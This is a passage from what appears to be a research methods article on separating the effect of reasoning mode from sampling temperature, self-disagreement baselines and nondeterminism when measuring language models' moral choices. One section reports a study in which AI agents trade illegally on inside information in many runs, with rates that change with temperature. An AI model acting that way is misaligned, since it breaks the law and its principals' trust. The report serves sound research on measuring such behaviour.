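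Using the same temperature doesn't make choices equally random. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had Gemma 4 31B play a game with two actions at temperature 1, with reasoning on. The prompt came in several versions that changed the actions' labels and order and the size of the prizes. In 65 of the 72 versions that offered a larger prize for one action, the model chose that action in all 40 replies. When the prizes favoured neither action, it chose the one listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so each was chosen exactly half the time overall, even though the model always chose by position.

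If a model's choices are more consistent in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode at the same temperature, reasoning may be the cause. Raising the temperature in thinking mode until both modes looked equally random would hide the difference.

### Temperature and refusals in "The Instability of Safety"

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how temperature affects whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen gave 876 such requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. Top-p and top-k were off, so they couldn't add to the effect of temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

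The table shows the percentage of requests for which the five responses at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

Some labels varied even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), partly because the models' responses varied. Qwen2.5 produced five identical responses for only 17.6% of requests. The labelling also added variation, since Claude gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen2.5 requests whose five responses were identical. An experimenter who uses a model to label free-text answers should therefore have it label some of them twice.

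Larsen also tested how often a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of the five, using labels from a larger Llama model. It matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the single answer is also one of the five.

An experimenter could easily mistake this loss of agreement for an effect of reasoning. Suppose they take one answer per request in each mode, with non-thinking mode at temperature 0 and thinking mode at temperature 1. If both modes were as variable as Llama at those temperatures and had the same majority verdicts, the two answers would still differ on roughly one request in ten. The biggest change in moral verdicts that Madur found between modes was about that large.

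Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its labels agreed across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed. By this measure, 89.3% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, while none of those about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that instability is concentrated where the boundary of harm is unclear. Moral dilemmas often have no clear boundary either, so their stability may be closer to that of the copyright requests, although Larsen did not test any.

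### Temperature sweeps on moral and preference questions

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) found the largest shift among recent temperature sweeps. The study placed seven models in a scenario where an AI agent can trade illegally on inside information, and ran it 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, after which the rate fell. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small 3.2's rate stayed between 59% and 76%, declining slightly as temperature rose.

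Repeated batches of 300 runs at the same temperature differed by only 3 to 10 points, so noise can't explain the DeepSeek result. The one-token formula can't explain it either, because under that formula a choice probability can't rise with temperature and then fall. The agent's response is longer than one token, so temperature can change the text that leads up to the decision.

Three of the seven models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, did not break the law at any temperature. GPT-5's result may be weak evidence about the effect of temperature, because *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists the GPT-5 family among the models that reject a temperature setting.

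Other studies found much smaller effects. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) ran 1,000 trials per condition and found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 hardly changed how often three models cooperated. *EMNLP* (2025) profiled the moral reasoning of 14 models and concluded that temperature played a minor role. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 225 scenarios about cultural values and found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended temperatures.

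These results are compatible with the large shifts in the trading scenario. A model with a strong preference will choose the same option at almost any temperature, as in the last column of the first table. Didenko and colleagues also compared averages on two broad value scales, each covering about 112 scenarios, so opposite shifts on individual items could have cancelled out.

Some measures, such as rankings, are insensitive to temperature by design. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B choose between countries and found nearly the same ranking at every temperature tested, with rank correlations of at least 0.976. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found correlations above 0.99 between the average preferences of GPT-4o models at different temperatures. But if lowering the temperature moves every choice probability away from 0.5, the ranking can stay the same while the probabilities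 change a lot. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that temperature can't create a difference between modes.

None of these sweeps varied temperature with reasoning both on and off in the same model. In a separate test, Didenko and colleagues turned reasoning on for five models and found that 90% to 97% of the choices matched those made without it. But they didn't repeat that test at several temperatures, so it doesn't show whether the effect of reasoning depends on temperature. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off, but repeated its greedy experiments at temperature 0.7 only on the older Qwen2.5 models.

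### Running non-thinking mode at thinking mode's settings

The simplest way to separate the two effects is to run non-thinking mode at the sampling settings that thinking mode uses, if the provider states them. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same settings with thinking on and off to test whether a model takes "Some boys play" to mean that not all of them do. In Qwen3, the two prompts differed only by an empty thinking block. Thinking reduced the share of "not all" readings by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-8B (95% confidence interval 17 to 41) and by 51 points in Qwen3-32B. Because the settings matched, a difference in temperature can't explain these reductions. The experiment was about language, not values, but the same design works for moral questions.

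Matching temperatures removes the false difference between modes, but the size of the real difference still depends on the temperature used. Suppose reasoning changes the score gap between A and B from 0.4 to −0.4 and, for simplicity, that temperature doesn't affect the reasoning trace. The probability of choosing A then falls from 0.60 to 0.40 at temperature 1, from 0.64 to 0.36 at 0.7, and from 1 to 0 under greedy decoding. The same change in preference therefore produces a mode difference of −0.20, −0.28 or −1.00. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found a similar pattern when it compared how Llama chose between countries in different contexts. At temperature 1, 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts were statistically significant, compared with 25 to 31 at lower temperatures. Any report of a mode difference should therefore state the temperature.

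Using greedy decoding both with and without reasoning removes most of the randomness, but it can cause the reasoning to loop, as *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of writing code for 3D objects, Gemini 3 Flash Lite used about 63,000 thinking tokens per task at temperature 0 and 4,000 at 0.7. The larger Gemini 3 Pro did not have this problem.

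Madur requested temperature 0 in both modes for Qwen3.5, the model with the largest change in verdicts. Unequal temperatures are therefore unlikely to have caused that change, but greedy decoding may have altered the reasoning traces. Running the same comparison at temperature 0.6 would help show whether it did.

Greedy decoding also makes the result depend more on which items the experimenter chose. Suppose the choice probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance across items is 1/12. With one-token answers, greedy decoding turns each probability into 0 or 1, which raises the variance to 1/4. Estimating a mode's average to the same precision would then take three times as many items, even with unlimited samples of each. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning from the statistician Evan Miller, who describes the same problem and the same increase in variance.

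### When the thinking temperature is unknown

If the provider doesn't state the thinking temperature, the experimenter can still draw a conclusion about the effect of reasoning when non-thinking mode gives one-token answers to a question with two options. Temperature can't change which option is more likely, so the non-thinking choice probability stays on the same side of 0.5 at every temperature.

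Suppose the model chooses A with probability 0.60 in non-thinking mode at temperature 1 and 0.30 in thinking mode at an unknown temperature. At that unknown temperature, non-thinking mode would choose A with a probability between 0.5 and 1. The difference between the modes at the same temperature, thinking minus non-thinking, is therefore between −0.20 and −0.70, so it must be negative. A top-p cut-off doesn't change this conclusion, because it can only increase the leading option's probability.

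If the thinking probability is 0.80, the non-thinking probability at the unknown temperature could be higher or lower, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models. If the hidden temperature is in that range and there is no top-p cut-off, the non-thinking probability would be between 0.60 and 0.66, and the difference between modes would be between 0.14 and 0.20.

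This argument applies to one item at a time, and both estimates need enough samples to place them reliably on one side of 0.5. It doesn't apply if the non-thinking model writes an explanation before its verdict, because temperature then affects the explanation as well.

### Crossing mode with temperature

With an open-weight model, experimenters can run a more informative experiment by testing both modes at each of several temperatures. They can then measure the effect of reasoning at each temperature and the effect of temperature in each mode. Top-p should stay at 1 and top-k should be off, or the cut-offs will remove different options at different temperatures.

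Here is a hypothetical result for one item. The non-thinking row follows the formula with d = 0.4.

| Choice probability | T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking mode | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Thinking mode | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mode difference | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

An experimenter who compared thinking mode at temperature 0.6 with non-thinking mode at temperature 1 would find a gap of 0.30. The crossed design offers two valid ways to calculate how much of this gap is due to temperature. Lowering the non-thinking temperature to 0.6 narrows the gap by 0.06, leaving 0.24 for reasoning. Raising the thinking temperature to 1 narrows it by only 0.02, leaving 0.28. The results differ because temperature has a larger effect in non-thinking mode, so reporting the whole table is clearer than giving a single figure for "the effect of reasoning".

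Foster ran part of this design on three open-weight models, testing non-thinking mode at seven temperatures from 0.25 to 2 but thinking mode only at 1. The two modes can therefore be compared at temperature 1, but the results can't show how temperature affects reasoning. Foster also kept a temperature only if at least 95% of the replies in a first batch were valid. This rule is worth copying because a very high temperature can produce so much unreadable text that the remaining answers no longer represent the model's choices.

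With open weights, the experimenter can also set one temperature for the trace and another for the final answer. If changing only the answer's temperature makes no difference, the temperature effect must come from the trace. This result is likely for models that are nearly certain of their answer by the end of a trace, as Yuan and colleagues found for Gemma 3.

The crossed design can show that a difference between modes on one model is not caused by temperature. That result doesn't establish the same for a closed model, even one from the same company, because the two may have been trained differently. The design also multiplies the cost, since three temperatures in two modes make six conditions, half of which require full reasoning traces. An experimenter on a small budget could run all six on a random subset of the items and use the same temperature in both modes for the rest.

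### Reporting whether the sign survives

The experimenter should report whether the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning modes has the same sign at every setting tested. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) did this for a different effect. In a simulation of how social norms develop, it tested whether asking models what they expected of others changed how much they contributed to a group. The effect was positive at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 in every model family.

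A consistent sign supports a claim about direction, such as "thinking makes this model more willing to pull the lever". It doesn't show whether the effect is large, and it can also arise by chance. If reasoning had no effect and the four estimates were independent, all four would have the same sign one time in eight. When thinking mode has a fixed temperature, the experimenter often compares one set of thinking samples with several non-thinking sets. An unusual set of thinking samples would then push all the differences in the same direction, which makes chance agreement even more likely. Papers should therefore report a confidence interval for each difference.

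If the sign of reasoning's effect changes with temperature, the experimenter should report the settings where this happens. Suppose thinking raises the choice probability at temperatures of 0.6 and above but lowers it under greedy decoding. If the greedy traces are full of loops, the loops probably caused the reversal, and the result at normal temperatures can be kept. If the traces look normal, a general claim about the effect of reasoning would be wrong for this model.

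### Matched or recommended settings

Some researchers use the same sampling settings with and without reasoning, while others use the settings recommended for each mode. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a study of how reasoning helps models remember facts, did both. It used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 in both modes of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but followed the separate recommendations for each mode of Qwen3-32B. Sampling settings could therefore have contributed to any difference between the modes in Qwen, but not in Gemini.

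The argument for recommended settings is that people actually use the model with them. Developers choose them to suit each mode, and using the same settings for both modes moves at least one away from its recommended values. If a company wants to know whether turning thinking on will change the advice its customers receive, a test with matched settings measures something different. *AIDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, used the provider's recommended settings for every model it ranked.

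But such a test can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the settings. With a one-token answer, Qwen3's non-thinking settings would remove the 15% option in the top-p example, while the thinking settings would leave it at about 5%. Users would see this difference, but reasoning would not have caused it.

For a claim that reasoning changes a model's value choices, the main result should be the matched comparison, in which both modes use the same decoding settings. An experimenter can run thinking mode once at its recommended settings, then run non-thinking mode at those same settings for the matched comparison and again at its own recommended settings for the comparison that users experience. The second comparison is worth adding because it requires only one more non-thinking run, which takes less compute than a thinking run because the model writes no reasoning trace.

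## Measuring how often one mode disagrees with itself

Even with matched decoding, some answers will differ between the two modes by chance. To find out how many, the experimenter can run each mode twice with nothing changed and compare the answers. The flip rate is the share of items on which two sets of samples give different answers, and the same-mode baseline is the flip rate between two runs of one mode. If the flip rate between the modes is 20% and each mode's baseline is also 20%, the flips are no evidence that reasoning changed anything.

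### Running the baseline

1. Decide what counts as the answer to an item: a single sample, or the majority of an odd number of samples. The baseline must use the same rule as the main comparison. Refusals and unreadable responses should be categories of their own.
2. Run non-thinking mode twice and thinking mode twice on every item. Mix the calls from all four runs in random order over the same hours.
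3. Check that every call produced a new response. A reused seed, or a script that stores old responses and returns them again, can make two runs agree perfectly.
4. Calculate the flip rate between the two non-thinking runs, then between the two thinking runs.
5. Calculate the flip rate between the modes for all four pairings of a non-thinking run with a thinking run, and average the four results.
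6. Subtract the average of the two same-mode baselines. The remainder is the excess flip rate.

Suppose an experiment has 100 dilemmas. Two runs in non-thinking mode give different verdicts on 18 of them, and two runs in thinking mode differ on 12, so the average disagreement within a mode is 15%. A non-thinking run and a thinking run differ on 22 dilemmas on average, which exceeds the within-mode average by 22 − 15 = 7 percentage points. An experimenter who had run each mode only once would probably have reported that reasoning changed about 22 verdicts.

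With more than two samples per item, every pair of samples can contribute to the estimated flip rate. If k of N samples in one mode choose option A and the rest choose B, the estimate for that item is 2k(N − k) / (N(N − 1)). For example, if six of ten samples choose A, the estimate is 0.53.

### How many flips chance produces

Let p be the probability that the model chooses A on an item with two options. Two samples from the same mode disagree if the first is A and the second is B, or the reverse, so

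flip rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 48% at p = 0.6 and 18% at p = 0.9. It peaks at 50% when the model is evenly split.

Many experimenters take several samples and keep the majority answer, as Madur did with three per mode. If each sample picks A with probability p, A wins a vote of three with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is 0.648, so two such votes disagree with probability 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or about 46%. The table gives the chance that two votes disagree for several values of p.

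| Choice probability | One sample | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Voting works well when the model already has a clear preference and hardly helps when it doesn't. This is a problem for value experiments, which tend to use contested dilemmas because reasoning seems most likely to matter there. At p = 0.9, a vote of three samples lowers the flip rate to 5%, but reaching the same rate at p = 0.6 takes about 90 samples per vote.

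A mixed set of items shows the same problem. Suppose 80 of 100 items have a choice probability of 0.98 and the other 20 have one of 0.6. Two single-sample runs of the same mode would disagree on about 13 items. Two runs that each take a majority vote of three samples would disagree on about 9, nearly all of them among the 20 contested items. Chance alone can therefore concentrate flips on the hardest dilemmas, which a reader might mistake for a sign that the model had thought harder about them.

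A majority vote also loses information, since it treats a 2–1 split the same as a 3–0 split. Estimating the choice probability from the same samples keeps that difference.

### When the modes really differ

Now let p be the choice probability in non-thinking mode and q the one in thinking mode. The modes disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two baselines, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), leaves

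excess = (p − q)²

Averaged over items, the excess flip rate therefore estimates the mean squared difference between modes. With more than two options, it estimates half the sum of the squared differences across options, averaged over items. Because the differences are squared, small ones add little to the flip rate. A difference of 0.3 on every item adds 9 percentage points, but a difference of 0.1 adds only 1 point, which would be very hard to detect above a baseline of 40%.

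Opposite effects can't cancel in the excess disagreement, as they can in the average mode difference. Shifts of +0.3 on half the items and −0.3 on the rest give an average difference of zero but an excess of 9 points, so it makes sense to report both numbers.

The same excess can come from large changes on a few items or smaller changes on many. The 7 points in the example above could mean that reasoning completely reversed the choice on 7 of the 100 items, or that it shifted the choice probability by about 0.26 on all of them. More samples per item would distinguish the two.

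The formula also shows why the experimenter needs a baseline for each mode. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the modes disagree 42% of the time. Non-thinking mode disagrees with itself 48% of the time, so an experimenter who measured only that baseline would conclude that reasoning had no effect. The two baselines average 33%, and subtracting this from 42% gives the correct excess of 9 points. Option A is the most likely answer in both modes here, so an excess can occur because one mode is more consistent, even when the leading answer stays the same.

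*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used this calculation on a model that judges other models' answers. GPT-4.1 compared two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts, under eight sets of instructions, with the temperature at 0. Each outcome was a win for either answer or a tie. Rerunning the default instructions unchanged altered 21.2% of the outcomes.

Some of Yorke's instructions asked the judge to reason before its verdict, and others asked for the verdict alone. Baselines ranged from 17.7% to 21.2% with reasoning and from 2.0% to 7.0% without. Switching from the default to the simplest verdict-only instructions changed 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 points more than the average of the two baselines. The excess would have been 20.5 points over the default's baseline alone and 36.0 points over the verdict-only baseline alone. The verdict-only instructions also left out some other guidance, so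 reasoning may not be the whole cause of the gap. Even so, the example is a reason not to assume that one mode's baseline applies to the other.

The average score hid most of this instability. Between the first two default runs, 105 outcomes changed, but 56 went in one direction and 49 in the other, so the overall score moved by only about a point. A rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes where the two answers had tied in a separate run, and about 5% where the gap had been large.

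If the experimenter picks "contested" items from the same samples used to count flips, items that happened to vary in those samples will look less stable than they are. Using a separate run to identify the close cases avoids this bias.

### Baselines on moral questions

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured self-disagreement on 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models assigned blame in one of five categories, three times per conflict, at temperature 0.4. The study then changed the wording of the conflicts and counted how often the verdict changed.

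| Model | Three unchanged runs not unanimous | Flips after trivial edits | Flips after a change in point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits, such as adding an irrelevant detail, have an effect largely within the noise. This is doubtful for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate after trivial edits was nearly twice its own baseline. The two columns also measure different things. The baseline counts any disagreement among three runs, while the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of three. For an item with two likely verdicts, the chance of any disagreement among three runs is 3p(1 − p), or 27% at p = 0.9, but the chance that one new run contradicts the majority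 is only 12%.

For every value of p, the second quantity is between a third and two thirds of the first. A like-for-like baseline would therefore average about 3% to 5.5%, and the trivial edits would exceed it. The effect of changing the point of view is far above the noise on either measure. A reasoning experiment would have the same mismatch if it compared majority votes between modes but single samples within a mode.

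A model's verdict on a conflict is more likely to flip under rewording when its verdicts on the original wording vary more. For 200 of the conflicts, the study took 15 samples from each model, measured the spread of verdicts in 14 of them, and compared the remaining one with the verdicts on reworded versions. The correlation between spread and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

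Baselines can differ a lot between models even on the same questions, so a baseline borrowed from another model is of little use. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* sent identical prompts to three models days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and a Claude Haiku model 97.5%, but a model called Luna, running at temperature 1, did so only 85.6% of the time, though its average position on the questions moved by just 0.001. Over gaps that long, changes to the service could cause some of the disagreement, so this kind of repeat suits an experiment whose two modes also ran weeks apart. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested models as judges at temperature 0 and found flip rates ranging from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

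Thinking mode costs more to repeat than non-thinking mode, so experimenters may be tempted to skip it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested how far attempts to influence a model shift its moral choices. It reran its uninfluenced condition with fresh random draws, and the results moved by an average of 1.1 percentage points on one benchmark and 1.7 on another. The influence effects were 10 to 14 times larger, so chance can't explain them. But because of the cost, the reruns covered only the models without reasoning. If reasoning makes answers more variable, that noise estimate is too low for the reasoning models. Rerunning thinking mode on a random subset of items would cost less than a full repeat and be much better than assuming that both modes are equally noisy.

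### Run-to-run variation in accuracy studies

The largest repeated-run studies measure accuracy on problems with right answers. Accuracy on one problem is the choice probability of the correct answer, so the same arithmetic applies. If the items vary independently within a run, the standard deviation of a run's average score over n items is

SD = √(F / 2n)

where F is the same-mode flip rate in correct and incorrect answers. With 100 items and a flip rate of 20%, a run's average varies by about 3 percentage points.

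Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, using 20 seeds per model. Two of the sets had 30 and 40 problems, so one answer changed the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The largest variation they report, 15 points, is more likely the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring seeds than a standard deviation, because sampling alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points with 30 independent problems. They later tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and nine models developed from it, using ten seeds, and found standard deviations of 3.3 to 7.7 points on the 30-problem set.

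Those tests overturned some published results. The developers of OpenRS, a family of reasoning models, had reported gains of 10% to 15% from extra training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the original model. They recommend running at least ten seeds on small test sets and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Accuracy on the 30-problem set also varied across five computing clusters, by up to 8% for one model and 6% for another, even after averaging over seeds. An experimenter who runs an open-weight model should therefore run both modes on the same machines to keep hardware from confounding the comparison.

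Variation persists when the test is larger and the model works as an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on 500 software problems, using two sets of supporting software and two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. By the formula above, this corresponds to a second attempt changing success to failure, or the reverse, on about 22% of problems.

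*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 10 reasoning strategies and 12 models on six tasks, 30 times each. On a question-answering task, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of paired runs, so a single comparison would have tied them or ranked them wrongly almost a quarter of the time. Changes that affected a whole run explained about 1% of the variation in scores. About a quarter of the variation remained unexplained after accounting for the task, the system and the item, and this part would include independent chance variation in each answer. This fits Yorke's finding that averages can stay stable while individual answers flip.

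Potatmitis and colleagues raised the effort setting on three models, with ten runs at each level, and found that more reasoning increased costs but did not reliably improve stability. Longer reasoning is therefore not a good reason to assume that thinking mode needs fewer repeats.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to value choices. Training pushes a model toward the right answer on a solvable problem, but it may not push toward any particular answer on a dilemma. Accuracy can also hide changes, because two different wrong answers get the same score. In a value experiment with three options, a switch between any two of them counts as a flip.

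Majority voting can improve results on mathematics problems because the majority answer is often more likely to be right than a single answer. This reason for discarding minority answers doesn't apply to a dilemma without a right answer. If a model recommends breaking a promise in 40% of its answers, that 40% is part of what the experimenter set out to measure.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

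The baseline is still needed at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws. Yorke's 21.2% came from runs at temperature 0, and Larsen's refusal labels also varied at that setting. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with one set of supporting software, Qwen3-32B's scores varied more at temperature 0 than at 0.6.

Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can change the scores slightly.

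*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that the order of the additions changes on a commercial service mainly because the number of requests the server is processing changes. The fastest way to split up the additions depends on how many requests share a batch. The same batch would give the same output every time, but a user can't control how many other people send requests at that moment, so the output varies unpredictably from the user's side.

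Thinking Machines asked the non-thinking model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this method took 42 seconds instead of 26, an acceptable slowdown for someone who needs exact repeatability on their own hardware.

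Such differences matter more when the model writes a long reasoning trace. In Madur's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning averaged 33 tokens and Qwen3.5's averaged 2,639. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, it would affect about 0.3% of Sonnet's responses and 23% of Qwen's.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens, after which one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched more widely and solved the problem.

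In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly by running two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of type of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. They also compared number formats, including BF16, a common 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, and FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven.

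On a set of 30 mathematics problems in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9.2 and 4.6 percentage points for the two reasoning models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the two ordinary ones. The length of a reasoning model's response to the same problem varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, the variation in accuracy was essentially zero. On a larger set of 500 problems, one reasoning model gave different texts on over 90% of problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy in BF16 still varied by only about one percentage point.

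If these results carry over to moral questions, thinking mode will disagree with itself more often than non-thinking mode, even under greedy decoding. The study used separate reasoning and ordinary models rather than two modes of one model, so the experimenter should still measure both modes.

### Why repeated greedy runs do not estimate the choice probability

This leftover variation cannot replace sampling, because sending a dilemma 100 times at temperature 0 and counting the answers does not measure choice probability. Greedy decoding varies only when two tokens are so close in probability that rounding can reverse their order, and how often each answer then appears depends on the server's load, not on the tokens' probabilities.

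The Feynman texts show how misleading such a count can be. The greedy runs split 992 to 8, but sampling at temperature 1 would have picked the two possible tokens about equally often, because rounding can change the choice only when their scores are almost equal. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the higher score, however small its lead. In one of the examples from Yuan, Li and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.8% to 43.9% on one machine setup, while on another "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point.

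Greedy decoding on a machine with a fixed setup may produce no variation to count. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that TinyLlama, a small model, always repeated its greedy output exactly in BF16, but often wrote something different when the format changed to FP16, another 16-bit format. A same-mode baseline of zero in such a test means only that the computer repeats its calculation. A one-token answer comes out the same every time whether the model gives it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, and in thinking mode every run follows the same reasoning trace.

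Two greedy runs can each be repeatable and still give different answers because of a tiny shift in a choice probability, such as from 0.51 to 0.49. Small changes in the prompt can cause such a shift too. Experimenters who have to use greedy decoding could make a few trivial edits to each item, such as changing an irrelevant detail, and count how often the answer changes within each mode. If trivial edits reverse as many answers as switching on reasoning does, the reversals that follow switching on reasoning aren't good evidence that reasoning matters.

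Sampling at a temperature above zero is the better choice where the provider allows it. Yuan, Li and colleagues recommend multiple sampled runs with error bars when there is enough computing power, and FP32 when there is only enough for a single greedy run. Rounding still affects sampled runs, but it only adds a little noise to draws that already follow the model's probabilities.

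## Sampling whole reasoning traces and handling unfinished ones

A model is often nearly certain of its answer by the end of a trace, so an experimenter who draws many answers from the same trace can learn almost nothing about the choice probability.

### How a trace settles on an answer

One token can determine a model's final answer long before the model states it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that they prompted to reason in its visible response. They took one response to each question and tried up to ten likely alternatives at each token position. From each alternative, they had the model finish the text 30 times and counted the final answers.

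One question involved an actress born on 19 June 1972. At first the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. After the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Tokens that look trivial can also change the answer. In one arithmetic problem, the most common answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

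Not every response has such a turning point. Bigelow and colleagues tested about 30 questions in each of seven tasks and found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a letter puzzle, 43% of responses to exam questions and none of the responses to a coin-flip puzzle.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise way to describe this process. Let pₖ be the probability that the model finally chooses A, given the first k tokens of its trace. Before the trace begins, this is the choice probability, p₀. The average of pₖ₊₁ over the possible next tokens equals pₖ, so the probability has no overall tendency to rise or fall, but in any single trace it usually moves towards 0 or 1. A choice probability of 0.6 can therefore mean that about 60% of traces end up almost certain of A and the rest almost certain of B.

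### Variance within and between traces

Let q be the probability of choosing A once a particular trace is complete. It varies from trace to trace, and its average over all traces is the choice probability p. If an answer counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, its variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The first part is the variance within traces, which comes from sampling the answer after the trace. The second is the variance between traces. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, uses the same split for correct and incorrect answers.

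Suppose 60% of a model's traces lead it to choose A with probability 0.99, and the other 40% lead it to choose B with probability 0.99. The overall probability of choosing A is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. The variance within traces is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the variance between traces is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.98² = 0.2305. About 96% of the total variance is therefore between traces.

If the experimenter generates one trace and draws 20 answers from it, about 99% or about 1% of them will be A, depending on the trace. Twenty new traces with one answer each will give about 60%, with ordinary sampling error. In general, with m traces and r answers from each, the estimate has variance

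(variance between) / m + (variance within) / (m × r)

| Design | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trace, 1 answer | 1 | 0.490 |
| 1 trace, 20 answers | 20 | 0.481 |
| 20 traces, 1 answer each | 20 | 0.110 |
| 20 traces, 20 answers each | 400 | 0.107 |

Twenty answers sampled from the same reasoning trace are hardly better than one. Each repeat therefore needs to regenerate the whole response, starting from the first token of the trace.

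Separate API requests normally each produce a new reasoning trace. If the experimenter instead asks for 20 answers in one response, or asks again in the same conversation, the later answers depend on the earlier text. Some systems also generate several traces internally and take a vote. Potatmitis and colleagues point out that this is not the same as rerunning the system. The vote gives one answer, so it counts as one sample.

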